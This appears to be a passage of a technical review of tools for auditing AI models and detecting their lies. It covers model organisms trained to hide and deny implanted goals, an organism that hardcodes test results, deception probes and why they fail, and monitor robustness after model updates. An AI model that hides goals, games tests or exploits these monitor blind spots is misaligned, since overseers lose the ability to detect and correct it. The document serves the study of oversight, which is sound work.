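The 19 organisms in the first three rows came from Szablewski and colleagues' collection. The healthier ones were easier to read, so damage made the logit lens look worse than it would on an intact model. The traces that Minder and colleagues found make tools look better. A test on organisms can therefore err in either direction, and the score alone doesn't show which.

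The correlation of 0.76 is also imprecise. Even if the 19 organisms were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.9, but they have only three quirks among them. Nor is the relationship general. Wang and colleagues themselves trained the 163 medical organisms, which favoured certain answers depending on a patient's gender, age or race. Healthier organisms revealed more about the racial bias but less about the gender bias. None of the models in these comparisons had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. Wang and colleagues add that they have shown only correlations, and that a researcher could improve an organism's scores on their measures without making it more realistic.

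Researchers also have not agreed on how to make a healthy model organism. Minder and colleagues recommended mixing in unrelated data, but Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Wang's group prefers to average the organism's weights with those of the original model. For one organism with an age bias, moving the weights a fifth of the way back to the original left the bias intact while the organism's other abilities began to recover.

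### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some organisms on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the organisms then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the organism to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. The researchers made one organism for each combination of behaviour, implanting method and method of preventing confessions, 56 in all.

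An AI agent then questioned each organism, using one extra tool at a time, and made ten guesses about what the organism was hiding. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on organisms trained on documents with the milder method of discouraging confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on those trained on conversations with the stricter method, although the list of behaviours was the same.

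The training method also changed which tools were useful. On the easiest group, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs with a tool that had the organism continue raw text from openings written by a second model. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by about 4 points on the hardest. A developer who chose tools using only the easiest group would have chosen some that lowered success on the hardest.

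The agent sometimes guessed wrong even when it had good evidence. One organism cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool detected activity related to the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A reviewer who doesn't know what to look for could waste a monitor's alarm in the same way.

Ward lists AuditBench among the worst-case model organisms, but Sheshadri and colleagues, who built it, warn that narrow training may make its models easier to audit than models whose problems arose more diffusely. If so, we can't assume that a tool that works on AuditBench will work on real cases on the grounds that real cases are easier. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on organisms made with many different recipes, since nobody knows which recipe produces organisms most like future models.

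### What counts as a lie

Deception is harder to check for than an invented citation because it depends on what the model believed and intended. Many researchers simplify the problem by looking only for lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest that took this definition from Liars' Bench, a collection of test cases that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. The organisers asked a model about a topic several times without any pressure to lie, treated a consistent answer as its belief, and used that belief to label its statements.

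Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why such labels can be wrong. A false answer may be only a reflex. Researchers trained a model to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name was Alice, and such a model need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. The model may also be playing a role. When a prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was an agent hiding a security breach from the US president, it wrote something like a scene from a novel, including descriptions of its own posture. Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim, which suggests that it was not lying.

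Training an organism doesn't avoid these problems, because training changes what the model says but may not give it the intended belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of organisms and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Naturally occurring cases are often at least as hard to label, since they have more possible explanations. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples of models under various kinds of pressure. When an AI judge with fuller information reviewed the labels, about a quarter changed.

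Cooney and colleagues also point out that researchers can only prove a model organism is lying if they have some way of detecting its lies, so lies that nobody can detect never enter the test. Measured recall is therefore likely to be too high. Smith and colleagues argue that, without trustworthy examples of strategic lies, nobody can test whether deception detectors catch them, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail.

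### Probes trained on instructed lying

The standard way to train a deception probe is to show a model the same statement under two instructions. In an example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), one prompt begins "Pretend you are an honest person" and the other "Pretend you are a deceptive person". The probe learns to tell the resulting activations apart.

The labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

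agreement = ½ × [(1 − *d*<sub>honest</sub>) + *d*<sub>deceptive</sub>]

Here *d* is the share of cases in which the model lies under each instruction. If a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 75%, so a quarter of the labels are wrong. In that study's game, probes trained on such labels did not consistently give higher scores to actual lies.

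Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructed lying and, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes, tested them in situations where the model deceived without being told to, such as concealing insider trading. They reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all responses, when it should have used one average score per response. With the threshold corrected, recall was 73%. Smith and colleagues also question whether the insider-trading case is spontaneous deception, since the prompt casts the model as a trading bot with an elaborate persona.

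Detectors of this kind did worse in later tests on other kinds of lying. Cooney and colleagues report that such detectors were close to chance in many settings on Liars' Bench. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), an AI judge reading the transcript did best overall there, but it could not detect one group of lies that depended on what the model knew. The same paper lists cues that earlier probes had picked up instead of lying, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was.

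To test lies that come from training, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One believes the user is a woman but denies it when asked. Its written reasoning mentions the belief, and it uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French. The researchers kept only lies where the reasoning showed the belief, and they refitted each detector to each organism. The table compares the detectors' performance on prompted lies by ordinary models and on the organisms' lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that a detector correctly clears, so 0.5 is chance.

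| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed lying | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If scores are bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a recall of only about 9% at a false positive rate of 1%. An AI judge that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this overstates how well the judge detects lies, because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

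To check whether the training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably did cause its decline. The other two detectors did badly even on these models, which suggests that they could not detect this type of lie at all. The researchers tested prompted lying on 31 models of very different sizes, but trained lying only on the two 27-billion-parameter models, so it is still unknown whether trained lies become easier or harder to detect in larger models.

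Hopkins and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned language models to detect lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Detectors trained on one type worked best on other types that looked similar on the surface.

A probe for deceptive intent may also miss a harmful model that is sincere. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two model organisms, one that knows it is deceiving and one that believes its harmful behaviour is right. In the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe flagged the deceptive organism in 96% of cases and the sincere one in 21%, which was below the 33% rate for an ordinary model.

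### Broader training data and a more natural test

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the best evidence that probes can do much better. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a statement the model should have known was false. In most cases, the falsehood contradicted something earlier in the transcript, so the researchers didn't have to guess what the model believed. They also used more elaborate probes, some of which combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

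They tested the probes on eight organisms with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection. The probes had to distinguish false denials of a real goal from honest denials of goals the organism didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five organisms, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one that underperforms at mathematics. This suggests that limited training data and simple designs explain part of the earlier failure. But a much simpler measure, the probability the organism assigned to admitting the lie when asked, did about as well (median AUROC 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe). Much of the signal was therefore available without reading activations, and a model that hides its goals better might not provide that signal.

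The eighth organism steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-user persona, may "believe" it has no hidden goal. A probe used in a safety test before release could therefore miss a hidden goal if the test never brings out the persona that has it.

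The same probes also detected agents pursuing hidden side tasks, with an AUROC of up to 0.987, but the researchers had instructed those agents to misbehave. A more natural test used models developed in China, which often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues hadn't implanted this behaviour, although the companies' training presumably had. On 90 such questions, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The test included only answers that an AI judge rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly true, so it left out the half-truths that a monitor would also have to judge.

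## Does a frozen probe keep working when the model changes?

Cooney and colleagues trained new lie detectors on each organism. A developer who keeps an old probe has a more basic problem, because the probe measures a direction whose meaning is known only in the model it was trained on. The probe's weights *w* define that direction in a model's activation space, and its score depends on how far a text's activations lie along it.

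Another model may have a different number of activations or layers, and even two models of the same shape can store the same information along different directions. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token. Probes trained on one model to predict answers to multiple-choice questions had an average AUROC of 0.97 on that model but 0.48 on the other, no better than guessing.

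Updating a model usually changes it less than replacing it does. Suppose unsafe and harmless activations differ by 3 standard deviations along the probe's direction, with the same spread in every direction. If an update rotates that difference by an angle θ, the difference along the probe's direction falls to 3 cos θ standard deviations.

| Rotation | Difference along the probe's direction | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
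|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 30° | 2.6 | 0.97 | 61% |
| 60° | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |

A 30° rotation barely changes the AUROC but lowers recall by 14 percentage points, even if the developer resets the threshold to keep false positives at 1%. The rotation preserves all the information, so a new probe trained on the rotated activations would perform as well as the old one did before the rotation.

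### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much routine updates damage frozen probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan tested four kinds of probe, which detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among harmless ones that resemble them. Duan trained each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the data, then applied it unchanged to updated versions of the same model.

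Five of the twelve updates used quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to reduce the computing resources it needs. The other seven used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights without changing the original ones. Three of these kept the additional weights separate, three merged them into the model, and one, QLoRA, trained them on top of a quantized model. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training run.

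Quantization did little damage to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of the 840 quantization tests and never fell below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests with ordinary LoRA, whether or not the weights were merged, and in 54% with QLoRA. About 14% of the probes became unusable. Duan suggests that quantization does less harm because its designers try to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

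The 2,520 tests are much weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be. They cover only two models, and merging the LoRA weights produces almost the same model as keeping them separate, so the same probes failed in both cases. This hardly matters for comparing quantization with fine-tuning, because the gap between them is so wide, but the exact percentages could be quite different for other models.

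| What the probe detects | Original median AUROC | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Tests with an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.10 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57% |
| Unsafe requests among harmless lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.03 | 8% |

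The probe for harmful requests shows why AUROC alone can mislead. Its median AUROC fell by only 0.024, which Duan would not count as a large drop, but its median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 0.10, so a developer would miss about ten more of every 100 harmful requests. The high-stakes probe lost even more recall with a smaller drop in AUROC. These recall figures are imprecise because each test set contained at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm. The medians also include the quantized models, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger.

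Probes for personal information degraded most. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may have altered the activations these probes read. Fine-tuning on refusals hardly affected the probe for unsafe requests. But Bakker and Louizos found a larger effect with the same collection of requests when they fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 256 or 512 examples that included short refusals. The AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one. A probe that still works after one round of fine-tuning may therefore fail after another with a similar purpose.

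### Drift, erasure and repair

A frozen probe can fail because the update erased the information it used, or because the update moved that information to a different direction. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the damage came from the change in direction.

A developer can repair drift without labelling which texts are unsafe. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a map *A* that turns each new list of activations *h*′ into something close to the old list *h*. The frozen probe then scores *Ah*′. If *A* is a matrix, *w*·(*Ah*′) equals (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h*′, so this is the same as replacing the probe's weights *w* with *A*ᵀ*w*.

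Duan tried this in 216 cases, and it worked in all 111 that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The probes for personal information, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Performance got worse when Duan mismatched the pairs of activations, so the repair depended on matching the same texts. Duan reports the recovery only in AUROC, so it is unclear how much recall returned at a 1% false positive rate.

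All of these updates kept the model's architecture, and the repair requires access to both versions. These results do not yet show that a developer can carry a probe over to a newly trained successor. In the 12 cases Duan compared, probes that read the model's response lost 0.08 of AUROC, while probes that read the user's prompt lost 0.03, which suggests caution about extending the repair to monitors that read responses.

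Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using information available before testing the updated model, such as the probe's original accuracy and layer. For an unfamiliar kind of update, the predicted and actual damage had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For an unfamiliar model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64. The predictor helped least in the case most like moving a probe to a new model, but the study used only two models, so the predictor had little data on how models differ.

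### Failures that look like confidence

A probe can stop working while its confidence stays fairly high. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR workshop paper, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the activations of two Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They simulated model updates by altering the activations rather than the models themselves. With random noise, AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Confidence depends on an example's distance from the boundary between the two classes, so noise can cause a confident error by moving an example well onto the wrong side.

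The size of the collapse is weak evidence about the effect of real updates. Sahoo and colleagues describe their noise as equivalent to a rotation of about 1°, but their formula implies about 31°. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 activations, giving the noise a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the original list of activations. The noise also differs randomly from one text to the next, which destroys information, whereas Duan found that real fine-tuning mostly moved it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates.

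They report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to the activations for every text. That is surprising, because adding the same vector should change all the scores by about the same amount and leave AUROC almost unchanged. They also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic text harder to detect. But their instruction-tuned model was also the larger of the two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of size.

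### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the problem of incompatible directions by describing each text through its relation to a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*. This is like describing a town by its distances from several known cities, which requires no shared map grid.

They first chose 300 anchors for questions about facts and mathematics, or 600 for safety, and ran the same anchors through every model. For each new text, they joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long list *u* and did the same for each anchor, giving a list *v*. They then calculated the angle between the two:

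angle = arccos( *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) )

With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, regardless of how many layers or activations the model has. Rotating all the activations together leaves these angles unchanged. Bakker and Louizos trained a probe on the angles from a source model and applied it unchanged to the angles from a target model. This requires running the anchors through the target model once, but it doesn't require labeling any of that model's outputs.

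The fact questions and safety tasks used six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the mathematics tasks used four models with 4 to 12 billion. The fact probes predicted which answer to a question was correct, and the mathematics probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it would be correct. The safety probes predicted whether another model, Llama Guard 3, would label an answer unsafe, so they learned to match that classifier's labels rather than human judgement.

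The table compares a probe's AUROC on its own model with its AUROC on other models. "Chosen source" means Bakker and Louizos picked the source probe that had transferred best among the other labelled models, without using labels from the target. The share kept is the fraction of the AUROC above 0.5 that remained after transfer.

| Test | Same model | Average source | Share kept | Chosen source | Share kept |
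|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 58% | 0.731 | 59% |
| Facts, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 99% | 0.962 | 100% |
| Safety, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.811 | 69% | 0.864 | 81% |
| Safety, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.816 | 84% | 0.836 | 90% |
| Mathematics, MATH | 0.818 | 0.752 | 79% | 0.780 | 88% |

Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep at least 85% of above-chance AUROC on average. That figure averages the results within each kind of task and depends on choosing the source model well. A developer with labelled data from only one source model can't make this choice and should expect results closer to those in the "average source" column.

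Most of the loss on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, came from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes from the other models did no better than chance on it. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B's own activations did well, so the information was present in them.

Bakker and Louizos found similar failures on models from outside the original groups. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself. On Toxic-chat, the safety probes had an AUROC of 0.67 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for OLMo-3-7B. Only some parts of GPT-OSS are active for each token, which may have contributed to the failures, but it differs from the other models in many other ways. Results for the new models were even lower on BeaverTails, but they are based on very few unsafe answers.

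Bakker and Louizos also looked for a way to predict, without labels, how well a probe would transfer. They compared how similarly pairs of models arranged the anchors, but this similarity was not a reliable predictor. A developer might therefore still need labelled examples from the target model to check whether the probe works on it, although the method was meant to avoid that need.

Anchored probes were more robust to updates than ordinary ones. After the fine-tuning on refusals, the anchored probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 of AUROC on the 3-billion-parameter model and about 0.01 or less on the 7-billion-parameter one.

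### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models of about 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the updates did not turn a weak model into a much stronger one. Bakker and Louizos ran one test across a large difference in size, using Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested transfer from smaller to larger models and from larger to smaller. The probes predicted which of two answers to an MMLU question was correct.

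| Probe trained on | AUROC on 1B | AUROC on 8B | AUROC on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 8B | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 70B | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

A probe trained on the smallest model performed almost as well on the largest model as a probe trained on the largest model itself, but probes from the larger models were near chance on the smallest. The small-to-large result seems encouraging for developers, who usually need to move monitors from weaker models to stronger ones.

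But the 1B probe did much better on the 70B model than on the 1B model, which suggests that the task became easier. A stronger model answers correctly more often, so a probe that had only learned to detect which answer the model was about to choose would look more accurate on it. The AUROC of transferred probes also fits this explanation, since it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the target model's answer accuracy across 36 combinations of model and question set. There is no similar reason to expect unsafe behaviour to be easier to detect from a stronger model's activations. The test would have been more informative if the probes had targeted something that doesn't depend on how often the model answers correctly.

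### Transfer at low false positive rates

The safety results look worse when false alarms are limited. Bakker and Louizos measured recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is far too high for a monitor that blocks ordinary users. On BeaverTails, recall fell from 82% on the same model to 55% on other models, or 64% with a chosen source. On Toxic-chat, it fell from 66% to 48%, or 53% with a chosen source.

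They did not report recall at a 1% false positive rate. If scores follow bell curves, the BeaverTails AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.811 would correspond to recall of roughly 49% on the same model and 14% after transfer. The same assumption predicts recall of 85% and 49% at a 10% false positive rate, reasonably close to the measured 82% and 55%, so the 1% estimates are at least plausible.

These figures also apply only if the developer resets the threshold for each target model. With the old threshold, a frozen probe could raise more false alarms or miss more unsafe answers.

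Probes perform even worse when the users change along with the model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, and applied them to other models answering real users' requests from Toxic-chat. AUROC was only 0.65, even with a chosen source. In the opposite direction, from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails, it was 0.80. The Toxic-chat examples tended to lie farther from the BeaverTails anchors, so the anchors may have represented real requests poorly.

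### Production probes for Gemini

A probe can also fail when its activation space stays the same, if stronger models attract longer or more complicated requests. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that a probe that works on short requests can fail on long ones. They changed the inputs but kept the same model, so their results don't measure transfer between Gemini versions.

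Researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on attacks surrounded by whole code repositories. A simple probe that averaged its score over every token missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Averaging dilutes the evidence. If 1,000 of a prompt's 900,000 tokens concern an attack, they carry only about 0.1% of the weight in the average.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely, because a few suspicious tokens can push a long harmless prompt over the threshold. One design that used maximum scores caught every long attack in the test but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues had set its threshold on short prompts, where it flagged about 1% of ordinary requests.

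The design they selected for further experiments takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. Training a different probe on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times the resources. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but the selected probe still missed 42% of attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

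## Can a probe's accuracy on a larger model be predicted from smaller ones?

A developer who doesn't trust a frozen probe can refit it, but must collect labelled examples before finding out how well the new probe works. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested whether a developer could predict the new probe's accuracy from probes on smaller models. They looked for a *scaling law*, a formula that relates performance to model size or the amount of data. Researchers already use such laws to predict pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text.

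### Paired examples

Wu and Wei built new test data because existing datasets were too easy. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 on all 14 publicly available safety datasets they checked. On half of them, a probe trained on just 32 labels reached 0.90 or more, which left little room for larger models to do better.

Their six datasets consist of pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair consists of the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army and the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. Another matches a harmful request for a printer that can produce passable twenty-pound notes with a harmless request about stage money. The datasets cover false statements, agreement with a user's false claims (sycophancy), breaches of a content policy, harmful requests, harmful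 requests hidden in jailbreaks, and harmful requests hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email.

The main experiments used 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models are ones that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe on each model. The simpler kind reads one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The other, which Cunningham and colleagues designed for Constitutional Classifiers++, reads every layer's activations at every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the simpler probe. Wu and Wei trained each probe on between 32 and a million labeled examples and tested it on 36,000 others.

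### The two laws

Wu and Wei measured each probe by its error, *E* = 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. With a million labels, the error depended on model size as follows:

*E*(*N*) = *A* · *N*<sup>−α</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters in billions, *A* is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and α determines how fast the error falls as models grow. When the law is fitted to the all-layer probe's errors on false statements in the seven Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling in size therefore multiplies the predicted error by 2<sup>−0.22</sup>, or 0.86. At 72 billion parameters, the law gives 0.15 × 72<sup>−0.22</sup> = 0.059, and the measured error was 0.056. The 72-billion-parameter model was one of the seven used to fit the law, so 0.059 is not a forecast.

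The second law adds the number of labels, *D*:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

With no labels, the fraction at the end is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches the floor *E*(*N*). The error is halfway between 0.5 and the floor when *D* = *B*/√*N*, so larger models need fewer labels to reach that point. With *B* = 3,400, the halfway point is about 4,800 labels for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 400 for the largest. The measured values were about 8,200 and 240.

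For a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 labels, the floor is 0.098 and the fraction is 3,400 / (3,400 + 26,458) = 0.114, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.14. The measured error was higher, since this model needed about 16,000 labels to reach 0.15. Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count, the second law was typically off by 0.03 and at worst by 0.115, so it is much less accurate than the first.

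Predicting from smaller models is still useful for choosing between probes. The simpler probe did better with few labels and the all-layer probe with many. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, laws fitted on smaller models predicted that the all-layer probe would start to outperform the simpler one at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100. Across 200 randomly drawn cases, choosing by these laws gave the better probe, or one almost as good, 82% of the time, compared with 68% for a fixed rule of switching at 10,000 labels.

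### Forecasts for larger models

Wu and Wei tested forecasts by fitting the first law to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicting the error at the next size up. Of 72 forecasts, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Forecasts made by extending a straight line through the two largest models in the fit were within 0.02 in only 54% of cases.

Neighbouring sizes often have similar errors, so a developer could instead assume that the next model's error will be the same as the last one's. Wu and Wei found that the law's forecasts were within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the assumption of no change. The forecasts share models and datasets, so the 24-point gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 39 points.

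The law's advantage is clearer when extrapolating to much larger models. Wu and Wei fitted it to Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and made 11 forecasts for each of the four larger sizes.

| Model forecast | Size compared with the largest model in the fit | Law within 0.02 | No change within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.5 times | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 5 times | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 11 times | 64% | 27% |
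| 72B | 24 times | 73% | 18% |

The law was about as accurate at 24 times the size as at 2.5 times, which is the best evidence so far that results on small models can predict how well a refitted probe will work on a much larger one. But these forecasts all cover one model family and assume a million labels. When Wu and Wei forecast the error at every label count for the two largest models, only 39% of the forecasts were within 0.02 of the actual error.

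### From AUROC to recall

The probe's AUROC on the largest model was 0.944, which is 0.056 below a perfect score, so a forecast error of 0.02 is more than a third of that gap. If scores for safe and unsafe cases follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.944 corresponds to a recall of 47% at a 1% false positive rate. An AUROC 0.02 lower corresponds to 38%, and one 0.02 higher to 59%. A developer with a forecast that Wu and Wei would count as accurate therefore may not know whether the probe will catch two-fifths or three-fifths of unsafe cases.

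Even a perfect forecast of AUROC wouldn't determine recall, because recall also depends on the shape of the score distributions. At an AUROC of 0.944 and a 1% false positive rate, recall is 14% if unsafe scores are half as spread out as harmless ones, and 73% if they are twice as spread out.

Wu and Wei partly solved this by fitting the laws to the miss rate instead of the AUROC. At a 1% false positive rate, the fitted curves for the all-layer probe typically differed from the measured miss rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset. These differences are for models used to fit the curves, so they don't show how accurately the curves would predict the miss rate on a larger model. The harmless examples were near-copies of the harmful ones, so a threshold that flags 1% of those harmless examples could flag a very different share of ordinary traffic.

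### What model size leaves out

The error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of dataset and family, but at very different rates. The table gives the results for false statements with the all-layer probe.

| Family | Sizes tested | Error multiplied by, per doubling in size | Error multiplied by, per tenfold increase | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 404 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 1,252 |
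| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 3,427 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 2,848 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1,449 |

A developer therefore has to fit the law separately to each family, and a few similar sizes are not enough. When Wu and Wei used only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 (the error grows with size) to 0.57 (the error falls by a third with each doubling in size). With four neighbouring sizes, the range narrowed to between 0.17 and 0.25. They concluded that α stabilises once the largest model is about ten times the size of the smallest.

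Models can also become stronger without getting larger. Wu and Wei tested the simpler probe on versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 saved at different points in training. The probe's error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released model. The size law would have predicted no change, because the number of parameters stayed the same.

Monitored models have usually been trained beyond the base model, which also shifts the probe's error. Wu and Wei probed the seven instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5. The laws fitted on the base models overestimated the error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. Overestimating is the safer mistake, but the law slightly underestimated the error for two later Qwen models. A law fitted to the instruction-trained versions worked better, and all four of its forecasts for the next size up were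 within 0.02 of the measured error.

It is also unclear whether to measure a mixture-of-experts model's size by all its parameters or only by those it uses for each token. One such Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token. The size law predicts an error of 0.028 using the total and 0.089 using the per-token count, and the measured error was 0.044.

The first law also predicts that the error will keep falling towards zero, which can't happen if some test labels are wrong. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe has a measured error of 0.03. Wu and Wei found almost no sign of such a limit up to 72 billion parameters, but it could make the law's forecast of the error too low for a much larger model.

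### How well other scaling forecasts have done

Forecasts of pretraining loss are far more precise than these. *Skaling* (2026) reports an average error of 0.6% when predicting the loss of 112 expensive training runs from cheaper ones. Developers care more about downstream measures, such as accuracy on a set of questions, which are harder to forecast.

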